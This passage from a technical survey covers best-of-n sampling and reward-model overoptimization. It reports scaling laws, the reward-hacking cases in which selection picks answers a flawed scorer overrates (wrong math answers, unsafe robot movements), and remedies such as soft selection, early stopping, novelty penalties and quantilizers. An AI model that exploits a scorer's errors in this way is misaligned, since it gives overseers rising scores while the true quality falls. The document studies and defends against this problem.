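Doubling $\beta$ halves the best possible gain but divides the n that achieves it by more than 100, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. With the smaller $\beta$, best-of-n would become worse than the generator alone only with more samples than anyone could draw in practice.

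Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. They could not find an equally good formula for the proxy score.

Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. As they grew, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and $\beta$ fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mostly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret the fall in $\beta$ as larger proxies becoming more robust to unusual answers.

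More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data gave no improvement over one, while a single pass over four times as much data helped substantially. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If that is right, a developer could estimate a proxy's robustness to optimization from an ordinary validation test.

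Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Because they tested only two generators, this is weak evidence that larger generators do not overoptimize more.

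Reinforcement learning followed a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. At the same proxy score, its gold score was initially lower than best-of-n's but later reached a higher peak.

These are all averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. Gao and colleagues print the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as chosen by a proxy with 12 million parameters:

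| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selects the right answer, but best-of-100 selects a tornado instead. The gold model is also an imperfect judge, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. A mistake that the proxy and the gold model share would not show up as overoptimization, so the real decline could be steeper than the measured one.

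### The effect of training data, revisited in 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule for how the height of the peak depends on it. They use M for the number of pairwise comparisons in the proxy's training data, not the number of candidates.

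The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. A generator with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. The experiment then measured the highest average gold score from best-of-n with each proxy, for n up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts.

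The peak rose linearly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57% for a linear fit in M. More comparisons therefore bring steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 6,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 0.42, while going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by only 0.34 and takes fifty times as many new comparisons.

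A simplified model explains the square root and the logarithm. Let every possible answer have a normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let a share $p$ of all answers be relevant to any given prompt. Two limits then apply. A system that stays within K nats of the generator can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. And M comparisons can mention at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data carry no information about any other answer, so the system can do no better than the best of those 2pM, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of a logarithm. Together,

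$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of a similar bound in which $\ln(p\sqrt{2M})$ replaces the second term.

This result keeps the 2022 law's early rise with $\sqrt{K}$ and adds the point at which the amount of training data must stop that rise. Beyond that point the bound stays flat, whereas the gold scores in the 2022 experiments fell, so a term like $-\beta d^2$ is still needed to describe the decline. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow with $\ln(pM)$. For best-of-n, that means raising n roughly in proportion to the amount of training data, or perhaps only to its square root, given the gap between their two bounds.

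The experiments support the square root less firmly than the logarithm. For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise that reversed a third of the labels, $\ln M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. With clean labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better. The experiments increased M only by adding prompts, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve therefore measures the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts.

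### Right and wrong answers

When a gold model judges the answers, it is unclear what "better" means. Yano and colleagues avoided this problem in October 2026 by using problems with checkable answers. They took a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, covering school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with six leading reward models. For each n, they drew n answers at random from the 10,000, picked the top-scoring one, and repeated this 1,000 times.

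The reported scores cover six reward models and three combinations of generator and benchmark, which makes 18 comparisons between correct and wrong answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve the same reward model, Skywork's 4-billion-parameter version.

Across individual problems, about 71% met both conditions for an eventual decline, a higher average score for correct answers and a wider spread for wrong ones. Yet average accuracy over the whole dataset kept rising up to n = 8,192. It collapsed in the subset that Yano and colleagues identified as cases of reward hacking:

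| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The decline is obvious in the hacking cases partly because Yano and colleagues selected those cases because they showed it. A team watching only the overall average would see steady improvement and might keep raising n.

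The prediction that accuracy eventually declines on most problems is compatible with a rising average, because the decline may begin only at a very large n. Putting the published averages and variances into the crossover formula from the previous section gives rough estimates of when wrong answers catch up with correct ones. For the reward model RAMO on school mathematics, this happens at about n = 20, and Yano and colleagues report particularly frequent hacking for RAMO. For the Allen Institute's model on a weak generator's answers to competition problems, the two variances are nearly equal (2.3 and 2.5), and the crossover is beyond $10^{100}$. Both models meet the condition for reward hacking, but only RAMO would show it in practice.

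### A verifier that makes mistakes on purpose

Experimenters don't control the errors in a real reward model, so Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, started with a program that correctly checks answers to school mathematics problems and introduced known amounts of error. A 1-billion-parameter model answered 512 questions 32 times each, and Hou ran best-of-32 on the same answers with different versions of the checker.

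| How Hou chose the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 20.9% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Checker that looks only at the format | 21.3% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |

The perfect checker exactly matches the coverage of the 32 samples. With one verdict in ten flipped, best-of-32 keeps only 57% of the possible gain, because where the generator is rarely right, the wrong answers that pass outnumber the correct ones, as with the flawed test suite in the previous section. With 30% of verdicts flipped, the system does worse than a majority vote.

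The format-only checker accepts any answer with the right layout, regardless of the number it contains, so selecting answers with it works about as well as choosing at random.

Hou also used the damaged checkers as the reward for reinforcement learning. Two training runs with 10% of verdicts flipped kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect checker. Random mistakes mostly cancel in training because it averages over thousands of verdicts, while selection depends on the verdicts for one question's candidates. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, and the format-only reward kept just 30% and 16% of the gain. The comparison used one small model and a single run with the perfect checker. Hou also notes that a learned reward model's mistakes are likely to be correlated, which could make them much more harmful to training.

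### Robot control

Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested best-of-n on robot control in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (November 2026). Their generator takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot arm. Every five control steps, it proposes n short sequences of movements. The scorer simulates each one and gives equal weight to safety and progress on the task, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence. The benchmark has 60 cases, such as placing an apple on a plate while avoiding obstacles or a simulated human hand. Khattar and colleagues ran each case ten times for every setting, with n from 1 to 75.

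The robot is simulated too, so the scorer's predictions could be exact. Khattar and colleagues introduced one of three errors into the scorer alone. One added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the scorer's simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Scorer | n | Task completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
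|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, every flawed scorer was still slightly better than no selection. The exact scorer more than halved the violations, but the flawed ones, taken together, reduced them only from 10.3% to 9.1%, so the errors removed most of the safety benefit.

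The claim in the paper's title rests on particular groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks involving people, where the scorer's simulation made the arm too strong, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a drink-handover task with noisy positions, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. These drops in completion amount to six runs out of 50 and four out of ten, and Khattar and colleagues say they chose the groups after seeing the results. When they extended the first comparison to 18 runs per task, completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. A similar fall in an obstacle-avoidance group became weaker. In both of these groups the predicted reward also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so they are not clean examples of a proxy rising while the true reward drops.

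The same obstacle-avoidance group with noisy positions is a better example. As n increased from 30 to 75, the predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their reward in an exact simulation fell from 0.023 to 0.022. The number of runs completed safely fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

The count of unsafe movements that the scorer predicted to be safe is stronger evidence than any of these reversals. It rose from 17 at n = 5 to 50 at n = 75 with the arm too weak, and from 16 to 42 with the arm too strong. For noisy positions, Khattar and colleagues replayed saved decisions with a rule that allows only movements predicted to be safe, and the count rose from 95 to 161. Part of that increase may come from 268 decisions that they left out at n = 5 because no candidate looked safe. Even so, the count rose with all three errors, and no filter that relies on the scorer's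 predictions can catch these movements. The robot also makes a selection at every turn, so one mistake can affect everything that follows.

### Where the decline appears

| Study | What picked the answers | What graded them | Largest n | Average quality as n rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | ROUGE and reward models | People | 2,048 | Rose, then fell, soonest for ROUGE |
| Gao and colleagues | Reward models, 3M to 3B | Gold model, 6B | 60,000 | Rose, then fell |
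| Yano and colleagues | Six reward models | Known answers | 8,192 | Rose overall, collapsed in some problems |
| Khattar and colleagues | Simulator with added errors | Exact simulator and task outcome | 75 | Rose slightly overall, fell in some groups |

The kind of error the scorer makes probably matters most. Hou's random flips affected right and wrong answers equally often, and such errors only lower the limit that accuracy approaches as n grows. The position noise in the robot experiment was also random, and the average result there was close to that of no selection, as expected if selection mostly picked lucky noise. For the average to decline, errors must be concentrated among the highest scores. Learned reward models make such errors because they have seen few examples of the unusual answers that a large n turns up. Khattar and colleagues cite a related result from Soovadeep Bakshi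 and Apurba Bose, who found that planning to maximize rewards learned from human preferences could cut a robot's true return by up to 76%.

How much of the decline an experiment shows also depends on how large n gets relative to the quality of the scorer. Gao and colleagues raised n to 60,000 with proxies as small as 3 million parameters, so they were bound to see more of the decline than a study that stops at 8,192 with modern reward models. The results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that more training data would raise the same reward model's peak, so a turning point measured for one scorer is a poor guide to another's.

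Averaging across problems can also hide declines, because the problems that best-of-n solves more often as n grows can outweigh those it starts to fail, as they did in Yano and colleagues' data. Detecting a decline on a single problem takes many samples. Yano and colleagues could do it because they had 10,000 answers to each problem and knew which were right, but a developer handling an ordinary user's question doesn't have that many answers or know which are right.

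## Ways to limit overoptimization

The remedy that takes the least compute is a smaller n. But the developer has to know the n at which the true reward peaks, and gives up the rare good answers that a larger n would find. With most other remedies, the system still draws many candidates but picks among them differently.

### Choosing less sharply

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n candidates as usual, then picks one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. The chance of picking candidate $i$, whose score is $r_i$, follows the softmax rule:

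$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, so the user gets an ordinary answer from the generator. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Here is what it does to the eight winter answers, with the geography teacher's grades from the previous section:

| $\lambda$ | Chance of returning the top-scoring answer | Average grade |
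|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 4.6 |
| 1 | 40% | 5.6 |
| 5 | 88% | 3.7 |
| Unlimited (ordinary best-of-8) | 100% | 3.0 |

Soft selection does much better than ordinary best-of-8 here, but best-of-3 on the same pool would average 6.1, which is higher than soft selection reaches at any $\lambda$. Whether soft selection comes out ahead in an experiment can therefore depend on whether it is compared with ordinary best-of-n at the same n or at the best n.

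Khalaf and colleagues first compared soft and ordinary best-of-n in a test where they controlled the scorer's errors. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy equal the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a worse answer. With 5% of answers affected, soft best-of-n with the best value of $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, with small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, tuning $\lambda$ in soft best-of-n and tuning n in ordinary best-of-n avoided the decline in true reward equally well. Where the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which means no selection.

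Softening matters most with a poor scorer. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, used prompts that try to provoke harmful answers and had a language model judge the results. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n and soft selection reduced the damage. They also prove that when scores run from 0 to 1, the KL divergence from the generator is at most

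$$\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda}}$$

This never exceeds $\lambda$, however large $n$ becomes. The fraction inside the logarithm also limits how much more common any single answer can become. The increase is largest when a candidate with the highest possible score competes against $n-1$ candidates with the lowest.

Khattar and colleagues tried four degrees of softness on their simulated robot, with n fixed at 75. The table shows a favourable setting for each error in the scorer.

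| Error in the scorer | Ordinary best-of-75: safe completion, violations | Soft best-of-75: safe completion, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% |

Each figure comes from 600 runs and has a sampling error of about two percentage points, so some of these gains may be due to chance. Two of the soft selection results also beat the 49.8% safe completion rate that ordinary selection reached with the exact scorer. If that isn't chance, softening may be compensating for a weakness in the scoring rule itself, which covers only the next five control steps. The best degree of softness depended on the scorer's error, which a developer usually wouldn't know.

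### Finding the right setting

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and $\lambda$. Khalaf and colleagues propose an alternative with only one, called *Best-of-Poisson*. The system draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with the result. Averaging the density $nu^{n-1}$ over this random n gives

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Apart from the first bracket, this is an exponential in the quantile $u$, which is the shape of the optimal tilted distribution. When the two distributions have the same average score, their KL divergences differ by less than 0.01 nats. Best-of-Poisson also allows a fractional average number of draws, such as 1.5, which helps when even best-of-2 selects too strongly. It doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself, since the true reward still falls if $\mu$ is too large.

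To choose the setting, Khalaf and colleagues wrote an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true reward. HedgeTune converts the scores to quantiles, then finds the setting at which a little more selection would neither raise nor lower the average true reward. For ordinary best-of-n, with $t(u)$ again the average true reward at quantile $u$, the condition is

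$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor after $t(u)$ is the rate at which an answer's frequency changes as n grows. It is positive above quantile $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below, so at n = 10 a slight increase in n makes only the top 10% or so of answers more common. At the best n, the true reward gained from answers becoming more common offsets the reward lost from the others becoming rarer. For soft best-of-n, the equivalent condition is that score and true reward have zero covariance among the returned answers.

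HedgeTune's main drawback is that it needs true-reward labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The resulting setting is an average over the calibration prompts and may be wrong for a particular prompt. HedgeTune also assumes that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. In the earlier counterexample, the condition above holds at the bottom of the dip as well as at the peak.

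### Stopping sooner

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. They draw candidates one at a time and fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far. They treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones, then use both in their turnover formula to estimate when the top wrong score will catch up with the top correct one. They stop sampling once they have at least 32 candidates, the lower-mean component has the wider spread, and the number of candidates has passed the estimated crossover. They then return the top-scoring candidate.

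Fitting the mixture takes little computation, and stopping early saves both generation and scoring. With a budget of 8,192 candidates, the results were:

| Reward model | All problems: plain, with stopping | Hacking cases: plain, with stopping | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork, 4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 28% |
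| Allen Institute, 8B | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 32% |

The rule roughly doubled accuracy on the hacking cases for three of the four models, but all four stayed below their n = 32 accuracy on those cases. Across all problems, the rule mostly saves money.

The stopping rule fails when the wrong answers have the higher average score, because it then mislabels wrong answers as correct and correct answers as wrong. If the wrong answers also have the wider spread, the rule never stops, and the result is ordinary best-of-n, whose accuracy falls steadily. If the correct answers have the wider spread, accuracy would dip and then recover at large n, but the rule stops before the recovery. Wrong answers had the higher average on 11% of the problems. The harmful case, in which the correct answers also had the wider spread, occurred on 1.4%, compared with 71% where stopping could help. Requiring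 the two averages to differ by at least one point cuts the harmful cases to 0.4% and keeps 57% of problems eligible.

A different weakness may matter more outside mathematics. The mixture only separates the scores into two groups, which for an essay question might be long and short answers. The crossover is also very sensitive to the spreads, and a few dozen scores give only a rough estimate of them.

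### Distrusting unusual candidates

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those in its training data, so another approach is to mark down answers that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turned around a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for visiting places it cannot yet predict. Their method, *caution*, works as follows:

1. Let the generator write ordinary answers to some training prompts. Nobody needs to label them.
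2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on these answers.
3. For each new candidate, measure how far the network's prediction is from the real activations, and subtract a multiple of the squared error from the score.

With $T(y)$ for the real activations, $P(y)$ for the predicted ones and $w$ for the strength of the penalty, the adjusted score is

$$r(y) - w\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2$$

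The method selects the candidate with the highest adjusted score. The extra computation at selection time is about the same as that needed to score each candidate with the reward model.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and n up to 512. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then also tested it on harder mathematics and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each entry gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

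| Test | Reward model alone | With caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, adding a penalty for unfamiliar answers beats ordinary best-of-n even at the best n, a stronger result than most remedies in this section achieve. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model was evidently a poor guide on those tests, and using the penalty alone is safer than relying on a bad scorer.

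A larger predictor network that reproduced the reward model's activations more accurately made selection worse, because it also predicted the activations for unusual answers well. Predicting a random network's activations instead, as is usual in reinforcement learning, did not improve peak accuracy.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a wordy wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it down to 996th. That answer did not follow the required layout, while the answer that caution ranked first was short, correct and properly laid out. Caution measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is wrong. In the winter example, the wrong daylight figures are part of the generator's ordinary output, so a predictor trained on that output would learn to predict them.

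Huang and colleagues apply the same suspicion to the whole distribution. They charge for chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in frequency more heavily than KL divergence does. Where a KL penalty leads to exponential tilting, a chi-squared penalty leads to a factor that grows in a straight line with the score above a cut-off and is zero below it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the cut-off is $c$, the factor is

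$$\frac{2(u-c)}{(1-c)^2}$$

and never exceeds $2/(1-c)$. With $c = 0$ this is exactly best-of-2. A weaker penalty moves the cut-off up and allows stronger selection.

Their algorithm uses rejection sampling to draw from this distribution, and they prove that it achieves the better error rate that best-of-n cannot reach in general. On GSM8K, with several generators, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while their method kept its gains.

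Even if the chi-squared method avoids a decline, Yu and colleagues write that it struggles to beat a well-tuned best-of-n for most combinations of generator and scorer. They attribute this to its penalizing all unusual answers alike. Sriraman and Block write that it can be arbitrarily worse than their own variant in win rate. These criticisms are informed, since Adam Block co-wrote both papers and the one on the chi-squared method.

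Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose between the exponential and straight-line rules for each prompt. They use a family of factors with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

$$\left[1 + (\alpha-1)\,\lambda r\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The plus sign means a negative bracket counts as zero. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the factor becomes the exponential, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is a straight line. If $\lambda r = 5$ for the top answer and 0 for the bottom one, the top answer's factor is 148 times the bottom one's under the exponential, 12 times at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 6 times at $\alpha = 2$.

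Hsu and colleagues choose how aggressively to select based on the shape of the score distribution near its maximum. They select aggressively when very high scores are rare and cautiously when many answers score near the maximum, a pattern they call a heavy tail. (This differs from the heavy tails discussed earlier, where a few scores are enormous.) They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, for a range of generators and reward models.

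As noted earlier, Yano and colleagues point out that a heavy tail does no harm if its answers are correct. But a rule that uses only scores must treat two prompts with identical scores the same way, even if the top-scoring answers are excellent for one and polished nonsense for the other.

### Improving the scorer

A better scorer raises the peak and delays the decline, as in the scaling experiments with larger reward models and more training data. A less resource-intensive option is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores, for instance by taking the lowest or subtracting a penalty when they disagree. This works if the models make different mistakes.

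In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization. The same year, in *Helping or Herding?*, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it, because models trained in similar ways make similar errors.

Averaging several scorers helps less when they share errors. In the normal model from earlier, best-of-100 reached a true reward of about 1.8 with one scorer. Suppose that half of the error's variance is common to every scorer and the other half is independent. Averaging five scorers then raises the winner's true reward to 2.0. Averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 2.05, while a perfect scorer would reach 2.5. Five scorers therefore give most of the benefit of averaging, with five times as much scoring computation. Closing the rest of the gap to a perfect scorer requires scorers that make different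 errors.

Developers can also adjust the known parts of a scorer. Khattar and colleagues refitted the relative weights of safety and task progress in their robot's score. When the simulated arm was too strong, refitting raised safe completions in tasks involving people from 34 of 50 runs, under soft selection with the original weights, to 43. Across all 57 cases they had not used for fitting, the safe completion rate rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When the arm was too weak, refitting made both safety and completion worse.

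### Quantilizers

Before most of this work, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* as an alternative to a maximizer. It ranks the available options by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how often the base distribution, here the generator, would produce each one. *New paper* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, introduces the idea with the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and does so regardless of whether this causes a crash.

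An option in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as common, and the rest disappear. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the harm that answer $y$ does, which nobody needs to know or be able to measure. If $Q$ is the generator's distribution and $P$ the quantilizer's, then

$$\sum_y P(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)$$

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the generator's answers, causes at most $1/q$ times the generator's expected harm. If the generator's answers cause an average of one unit of harm per million, a quantilizer with $q$ = 1% causes at most 100 units per million. This bound holds even if the harmful answers score highest.

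Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, with n in place of $1/q$. A quantilizer with $q$ = 1% is therefore no safer in the worst case than best-of-100. However, n also sets how many candidates the system draws, while $q$ can stay fixed as that number grows.

| Method | Most that selection can multiply an answer's frequency | Effect of drawing more candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $n$ | Limit rises in step |
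| Soft best-of-n, scores from 0 to 1 | $n/(1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda})$ | Limit levels off at $e^\lambda$ |
| Chi-squared rule, scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 | $2/(1-c)$ | None |
| Quantilizer | $1/q$ | None |

The variant Sriraman and Block propose is a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. They started from a penalty on answers that become more than M times as common as they were before selection, and proved that the best policy under it is to draw from the top $1/M$ of the scores. A system does this by drawing N candidates and returning a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 100 and 1,000 draws, it picks at random from the top ten. The M-fold limit holds exactly even with few draws. If an answer has probability $p$, the candidates include $Np$ copies on average, and each is returned with probability at most $M/N$, so the answer is returned with probability at most $Mp$.

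In the earlier example, the scorer wrongly ranks one answer in 10,000 first, so best-of-10,000 returns such an answer 63% of the time. With the same 10,000 candidates and M = 100, the quantilizer returns such an answer 1% of the time.

Sriraman and Block prove that their variant matches a well-tuned best-of-n on win rate, up to constants, and doesn't get worse as N grows. But M needs tuning just as n does, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where a decline at large n isn't a concern. In the full winter example, picking at random from the top quarter of answers gives an average grade of 7.8, compared with best-of-n's peak of 7.1. Picking from the top 5% gives an average of 3, because all of those answers have the wrong daylight figure.

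The guarantee also covers only a single selection. An agent that quantilizes each of 50 actions with $q$ = 50% could make a particular sequence of actions up to $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely. Quantilizing finished attempts instead keeps the limit at 2, but requires several complete attempts for each task.

### Errors that survive every remedy

Limiting selection cannot remove an error that is present at n = 1. Without selection, 5% of the generator's winter answers still give the wrong figure for London. A quantilizer's guarantee is also relative to the generator. If 20% of the generator's answers are harmful, with $q$ = 10% the formula allows every answer to be harmful.

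These methods also don't help with an error that every available scorer shares. If every member of an ensemble scores polish above accuracy, they will all favor the same wrong answer, and a penalty for disagreement won't lower its score. HedgeTune also fails if its source of true rewards shares the error. If a language model that also gave the polished answers high scores replaced the geography teacher, the measured reward would keep rising with n, and HedgeTune would recommend as much selection as possible.

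## What the scorer and the generator each contribute

When an error persists despite attempted fixes, a developer needs to know whether it comes from the generator or the scorer. A swap test helps with this. The developer replaces one of the two, keeps the other fixed, and compares the results.

Wahi provides an example small enough to work out exactly. The generator can write only five outputs, and two scorers rank them differently. Best-of-8 then returns the following:

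| Output | True quality | Generator alone | Best-of-8 with scorer A | Best-of-8 with scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| b | 0.5 | 30% | 16.4% | practically 0 |
| c | 0.9 | 16% | 55.4% | 0.4% |
| d | 0.4 | 3.5% | 23.9% | practically 0 |
| e | 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.9% | practically 0 |
| Average quality | | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.003 |

Scorer B gives its top score to the worthless output a, which the generator already produces half the time. Scorer A ranks a, b and c correctly but puts the rare outputs d and e above them. This error has little effect at n = 8, but by n = 64 the average quality has fallen to 0.35.

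With scorer A and a different generator that never writes d or e and writes c 20% of the time, best-of-8 averages 0.83. A larger n only brings the average closer to 0.9. The scorer still overrates d and e, but this does no harm because the generator never writes them.

### Swaps with real models

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, ran the test on agents that work in a computer terminal. At each step TMAX-9B, a generator with 9 billion parameters, proposed eight commands, and a scorer chose the one to run. The scorer saw the task, the history and the commands, but not the generator's reasoning. Only the scorer changed between these rows:

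| Scorer | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (one command per step) | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, choosing from the full list | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, comparing commands in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained to imitate GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons, in pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, choosing from the full list | 68.0% |

TMAX-9B often proposes a good command but can't pick it out of a list. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to pick the command adds 18 points. The imitation-trained scorer closes only part of that gap. Most of its remaining clear mistakes, as judged by another model, are about what a command does or whether it can run in the current environment.

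Changing the generator matters at least as much as changing the scorer. With no selection, the 4-billion-parameter version of TMAX solves 38.8% of the tasks and the 27-billion version solves 71.1%. The 27-billion version alone solves more tasks than the 9-billion version does with GPT-5.6 Sol choosing every command.

This swap is less clean than Wahi's because each chosen command changes the generator's next input and the per-turn KL limits add up.

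### Correct answers that the scorer cannot recognize

Best-of-n can fail because no candidate is correct, or because the scorer picks a wrong candidate over a correct one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. One attempt by GPT-5.4 nano fixed 67.0% of them. With eight attempts, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the bugs, and a system of language-model judges picked a correct one for 76.4%. Of the 118 bugs that the system missed, 105 had no correct candidate, so a better scorer could have helped with only the other 13.

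Drawing 16 attempts instead of eight raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. This generator may be unable to fix some of the remaining bugs, while others may need hundreds of attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish these cases.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that good coverage doesn't ensure that the scorer can recognize the good candidates. For example, a generator might propose each of 100 possible actions equally often, where 99 are useful and one is harmful. If the scorer has no information about which one is harmful, it can do no better than pick at random, and drawing more candidates doesn't help. Hou's format-only checker was close to this case.

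If the scorer has even a slight ability to tell useful from useless, repetition can in theory strengthen it. Suppose a judge prefers the useful candidate in a pair with probability $\tfrac12 + \sigma$. The chance that a majority of $r$ independent votes gets the pair wrong is at most

$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.4$, 15 votes bring this below 1%, and with $\sigma = 0.1$, it takes about 230. These counts assume that the votes are independent, but a judge that misreads a bug report once will probably misread it again. On the GPT-5.4 nano candidates, one vote per pair led to 75.5% of bugs fixed, three votes to 76.2% and 15 votes to 75.9%.

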